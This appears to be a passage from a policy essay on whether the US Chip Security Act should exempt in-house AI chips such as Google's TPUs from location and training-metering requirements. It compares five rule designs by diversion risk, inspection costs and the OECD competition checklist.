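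The OECD's *Competition Assessment Principles* (2010) warns against rules that raise some suppliers' costs relative to others', but adds that regulators need not aim for uniform costs. A startup that sells 10,000 chips will pay more per chip than Nvidia under almost any rule because it is small. Google, however, would pay nothing under a rule that covers only sold chips, and that difference comes from the rule's wording.

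For smuggling, a simple formula shows how much the risk matters:

cost of preventing one diversion = *c* / (*p* × *r*)

Here *c* is the compliance cost per chip, *p* is the chance that someone diverts the chip during its life, and *r* is the share of diversions that the feature prevents. Suppose compliance costs $10 per chip and the feature prevents half of all diversions. If smugglers would otherwise get one in 100 of the chips sold to foreign resellers, the cost per prevented diversion is $2,000. If they would otherwise get one in 10,000 of the chips that a large cloud company keeps, it is $200,000. A government might pay $2,000 to keep a $30,000 chip out of China but hesitate to pay $200,000.

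These rates are assumptions, and there are no reliable figures to replace them. In October Nvidia said the diversion found by authorities and the press was insignificant, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), but two months later Huang told senators he believed smuggling was happening. The value of *r* is uncertain too. A ping can show that a chip has moved but can't switch it off, so the check prevents little unless someone acts on the result.

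### How likely an in-house chip is to go missing

The case for treating in-house chips more lightly is fairly strong. Smugglers usually get chips through a sale, often via a reseller or a company set up for the purpose, and a TPU that goes from the factory to Google's own data centre is never sold. A smuggled TPU would also be hard to sell, since few developers outside Google know how to program it.

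Google also seems to be tracking the location of its in-house AI chips, and of others in its data centres, for security purposes. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (5 May 2025) attributes this to two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations. Google did not respond to a request for comment. The article, which Representative Foster's office has republished in full, doesn't describe the method. It might be a timed check of each chip or just a good inventory database.

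If the report is right, Google could comply with a location mandate cheaply, so it has less need for an exemption. The report also suggests that the low risk comes from Google's control of its buildings, not from the TPU's design. Google owns about a million H100-equivalents of other companies' chips, and it apparently tracks those too. Exempting only TPUs would treat two chips in the same building differently even though they are equally hard to steal.

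But Google's records alone would not prove anything to a government. Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would let it separate the chips that are very likely where they should be from those that need a closer look. A cloud provider with audited records could qualify its chips for the first group without location pings, whereas an exemption would put them there without anyone checking.

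Some in-house chips will go missing anyway. If Google keeps 3 million TPUs a year and thieves or dishonest staff take one in 10,000, it loses 300. That many Ironwood TPUs have slightly less computing power than the threshold in Commerce's November rule on remote access, so the loss would be small but not trivial. Internal tracking is also weakest against insiders, because an employee who can remove a chip may be able to edit its record.

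Disposal could be a bigger problem than theft. A cloud that installs 3 million chips this year will have to get rid of most of them within about five years. If a careless recycler let 1% of the 3 million escape, 30,000 chips would reach the second-hand market. Google can avoid this by destroying old TPUs, and until now it has had little reason to do anything else. But as more outside companies learn to use TPUs, the old ones will become worth selling. The attestation clause of the Chip Security Act covers disposal, perhaps for this reason.

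A TPU that Google sells is no longer protected by being in Google's data center, and it carries about the same risk as an Nvidia chip sold to the same buyer. An exemption based on who designed the chip would therefore cover a growing number of chips for which it is no longer justified.

In-house chips have no advantage when the concern is remote access, because a Chinese developer can rent TPUs in another country without smuggling them. Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act would have Commerce assess ways to verify whether a chip has been "illegally diverted or accessed", but its main duty covers only diversion. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres to a separate bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. If a provision like that exempted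 TPUs, Google could rent to customers that a neocloud had to turn away.

Rules against smuggling can reasonably put a lighter burden on chips that stay under one careful operator's control, whoever designed them. Some burden should remain, because someone has to confirm that the operator is careful.

### Why the exemption fails for training

Checks on how companies train AI models have a different target, the owner or renter of the chips. A regulator may want to know whether a developer has crossed a computing threshold or trained a model in the way it claimed, and Google is one of the developers it would check. Keeping a TPU in a guarded building makes it harder to steal but doesn't show what Google DeepMind trained on it.

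O'Gara and colleagues argue that developers' claims need outside verification because commercial pressure could lead companies to release models without adequate safety testing. They also worry that a company that suspects its rivals of breaking the rules may stop following them itself for fear of falling behind. If OpenAI had to meter its Nvidia chips while Google's TPUs were exempt, OpenAI would have to rely on Google's own claims about what it was training, which Google could easily make even if they were false.

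The exempt capacity would be very large. The revoked American order required a report for training runs of 10²⁶ operations. At 30% of peak speed, a common rule of thumb, 100,000 Ironwood TPUs could complete a run of that size in about 17 days. Those TPUs would provide roughly 6% of the TPU computing power that Epoch AI estimates Google owned at the end of 2025.

In-house training also leaves less independent evidence. Cloud billing records could stand in for metering, but Ansari points out that they cover only one provider and omit on-premises computing. When OpenAI trains on Microsoft's hardware, a regulator could compare OpenAI's report with Microsoft's records, but when Google DeepMind trains on Google's hardware, the report and the records come from the same company. By the equal-risk test, TPUs may therefore need more checking than rented Nvidia chips.

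The chips' performance counters raise the same problem, since the firmware gives the owner access to them. A lab that rents or buys an H100 did not write its firmware, but Google controls the firmware on its TPUs. Ansari suggests using existing counters where companies cooperate and a separate security processor where regulators need more assurance, and mentions open-source designs for such processors. Google could use its own counters and still meet the test if an outside laboratory had examined them.

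There are good objections to metering any chip. The technology isn't ready, it could reveal trade secrets, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) warns that people could use hardware monitoring to spy unreasonably on legitimate users. These are reasons to delay metering or limit it to very large training runs. They apply to Nvidia's H100 as much as to Google's in-house TPU, so they don't support exempting only the TPU.

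An exemption from metering might also distort competition more than an exemption from a location check. The location check might cost $10 a chip, but a developer could value avoiding scrutiny at far more than that. Labs that already design chips, as OpenAI now does with Broadcom, would have a new reason to move their most sensitive work onto those chips.

### Five ways to write the rule

Congress could require the same feature on every AI chip above a certain performance, whether its designer sells it or keeps it. This would remove Google's advantage, and companies that sell location software would gain customers. Among chip sellers, Nvidia would gain most because it has already built much of what the rule would require. Enforcement would be cheap, since a regulator could test each design once and wouldn't have to read any sales contracts. But the rule would add expense to chips that hardly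 ever go missing, and a designer could avoid it by keeping a chip just below the performance limit. O'Gara and colleagues also note that chips and the networks between them vary a great deal, so a feature designed around Nvidia's hardware might not work well on other designs.

Another design would let any operator attest for its chips if it met a published standard, which might cover building security, inventories by serial number, ownership, repair and disposal. Under the Chip Security Act's attestation clause, by contrast, American companies qualify by where they are headquartered, while foreign ones need a finding of reliability. A careful foreign neocloud, such as one in Amsterdam, would gain the most from the change, and American clouds would lose an advantage over it. Nvidia would keep customers who dislike trackers.

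A cloud could cheat on attestation by lying, so someone has to inspect its chips. Random inspection can catch large frauds with few checks, but small ones take many more. Suppose a cloud certifies 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 500. An inspector who asks to see 100 chips chosen at random from the inventory has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of finding none missing. If the cloud had sold only 50, that chance would be 61%, and the inspector would need to check almost 600 chips to reduce it to 5%.

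The inspector must also check that the chips are real. Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act* links to a story about an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China using fake servers. The allegation suggests that counting boxes is not enough. Each sampled chip should sign a random number with its secret key, so even attestation works better with some technology in the chip. Inspectors would be the main expense, and some foreign governments might not admit American ones.

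A third option is to impose a duty on anyone who runs computing power above a threshold. The 2023 American order had such a duty for cloud companies, covering clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second and connected at more than 100 gigabits a second. The computing threshold equals roughly 100,000 H100s or 43,000 Ironwood TPUs, and it applied regardless of who designed the chips. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is workable, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat. The duty would fall on the hyperscalers and the largest labs, and would spare universities, startups and most neoclouds.

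A threshold based on speed is easy to avoid. At 30% of peak, a cluster at the limit would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. A cluster half that size would take 77 days, and its owner would not have to report it. Counting total operations closes this gap. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total neared a threshold. Customers could still split work between providers, so the providers would have to share information. The threshold would also need regular updating, because the computing power used in frontier training has doubled about every six months, or sixteenfold every two years.

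Enforcement costs would be moderate because few companies would be above the threshold and their electricity use is hard to hide. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the chips alone draw about 70 megawatts, although regulators can't tell from power use whether a cluster is training AI or doing other heavy computing. The threshold would do very little against smuggling, because someone who diverts 500 chips stays far below it.

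Congress could also exempt in-house chips until the first outside sale and then allow a transition period. The transition would let Amazon, for example, sell a few thousand Trainium chips before it had to bring the ones it kept into compliance, which would soften the penalty on a first outside sale. Amazon and Microsoft would gain more than Google, which already sells TPUs and so would gain only the transition period.

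This design is the easiest to game. A company could lease chips for five years instead of selling them, sell through a joint venture, or give each new generation a new name and claim another transition. Officials would have to read contracts and decide which chips count as the same design. The OECD's 2010 guide warns that "temporary" protections tend to become almost permanent because the suppliers that benefit lobby to keep them. A condition on equivalent products, like the one in the EU's Article 5(5), would require officials to make another judgment, and Google makes TPUs largely because they are cheaper.

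The trigger is also a poor measure of risk. When Google sells a TPU to Oracle, the TPUs in Google's Finnish data centre become slightly more attractive to thieves, because more people can use them, but no easier to steal. The first sale does not affect whether a regulator should check how Google trains its models.

Finally, a government or standards body could publish an open standard for identifying and locating chips, provide free code and shared servers, and help small vendors adopt it. Startups and AMD would gain, and Nvidia would lose some of its lead. Shared code and servers could reduce the need for grants. If a startup with 10,000 chips faced the $60 million engineering cost assumed earlier, it would need a $57 million grant to bring its cost down to 1% of a $30,000 chip price, and ten such startups would need $570 million. If shared code and servers cut the engineering cost to $5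 million, the startup would pay $500 a chip, or 1.7% of the price, without a grant.

Large sellers have the engineers to dominate a standards committee and could push for requirements that their own chips already meet. A company might also set up a small subsidiary to collect help meant for small sellers. A flaw in the shared code would affect everyone's chips. Testing chips against the standard would be fairly cheap, but somebody would have to maintain the standard for years. The standard doesn't settle which companies have to comply, so lawmakers would have to combine it with one of the other rule designs. Huizenga's text has Commerce develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt security mechanisms, which could include an open standard, but offers nothing specific to small sellers.

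The table shows how the four kinds of company would fare under each design.

| Design | Google | Nvidia | Chip startup | Foreign neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature on every chip | Pays for TPUs it keeps as well as those it sells | Low cost per chip, with much of the work done | High cost per chip | Same treatment as American clouds |
| Attestation open to any operator | Certifies its own chips and admits inspectors | Loses fewer orders to distrust | Little or no engineering | Gains most, but pays for audits |
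| Duty above a computing threshold | Covered, including TPUs | Only supplies the metering its largest customers need | Few customers covered, so little cost | Covered only if very large |
| Exemption until first sale | Keeps only the transition period | Covered from the start | Covered from the start | Pays on the chips it buys |
| Open standard with help | Low cost, may have to adapt its own system | Loses part of its lead | Gains most | More compliant chips to choose from |

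The startup is at a disadvantage when each seller has to build the feature on its own, and the neocloud is hurt when nationality decides who may attest. Open attestation with a shared standard would address both problems in rules against smuggling. A company that could not pass an inspection, or did not want one, could use the standard software instead. A computing threshold would work better for checks on training because it applies to the companies that do the training. But Congress would then need two sets of rules and two kinds of inspector, and members who want a single tracking requirement for every exported chip would probably see open attestation as a loophole.

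Nvidia's current policy, which makes Fleet Intelligence compulsory only for foreign neoclouds, is a poor model for either purpose. It places the same burden on foreign neoclouds with excellent security as on careless ones, and none on careless American clouds. Nvidia is entitled to set terms for its own customers, but a law that copied them would fail the equal-risk test.

### The OECD checklist as an outside test

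Officials can check these designs with the OECD's competition assessment checklist, which doesn't depend on the equal-risk test. The four groups of questions in the 2010 guide cover limits on the number or range of suppliers, on suppliers' ability to compete, on their incentive to compete, and on customers' choices and information. A "yes" to any question means that officials should study the effects on competition more closely, not that they should reject the proposal.

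A mandate that covers only sold chips would clearly raise some suppliers' costs significantly relative to others', at least for a startup. It would probably also raise the cost of entering the market. For Nvidia, a cost of $10 on a $30,000 chip is hardly significant.

The alternatives also raise problems under the checklist. A uniform feature raises the cost of entry and could favour one supplier's technology. Open attestation creates an authorisation process, which is a possible barrier under the guide, so the standard should be no stricter than security requires. The exemption until first sale gives incumbents and new entrants different costs if only companies that already keep large fleets get a transition. An industry-written standard is a form of self-regulation, and under the guide the government should keep the power to reject or replace it. The threshold has the fewest problems. The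 OECD expects the checklist to flag only a minority of regulations, but it would flag nearly every version of a chip mandate.

Because the checklist flags almost everything, officials have to compare the alternatives. The OECD's Competitive Neutrality Toolkit says they should prefer the least distorting option that still achieves the objective. An exemption for chips that their developer does not sell does poorly by that standard. For training, it defeats the objective, and open attestation would spare both Google and equally careful operators of Nvidia chips most of the cost of a location mandate.

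An example in the toolkit also shows how the answer depends on the market. In an imaginary tea market, one company has half the sales and three smaller ones share the rest. State support for the leader is likely to harm competition, while support for the smaller companies is unlikely to. In chip design, Google is one of the smaller companies, well behind Nvidia, so helping it might do no harm. But Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, and in that market the exemption helps the leader. The toolkit advises officials to examine related markets, which here means both chip sales and cloud rental.

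Any exception to neutrality also needs periodic review, and the Chip Security Act already includes a kind of review. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would report to Congress within two years of enactment, then annually for three more, on possible improvements to the security mechanisms and their cost. It could also waive requirements that put an undue burden on American competitiveness, but only under conditions that include a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Neither provision addresses distortions between American companies, so a startup that lost its business to an exempt TPU would have no ground for a waiver.

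Congress could fix part of this by adding one sentence that requires each report to include a finding on whether operators with similar diversion risk face similar costs. There may still be time to add it. The Korea Times reported on 11 November that the Senate's defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act, and Brendan Steinhauser told Marketplace that he expects policy concessions before anything passes. However, the reviews would end about five years after enactment, roughly when companies would be filling their data centres with chips they started designing because of the exemption.
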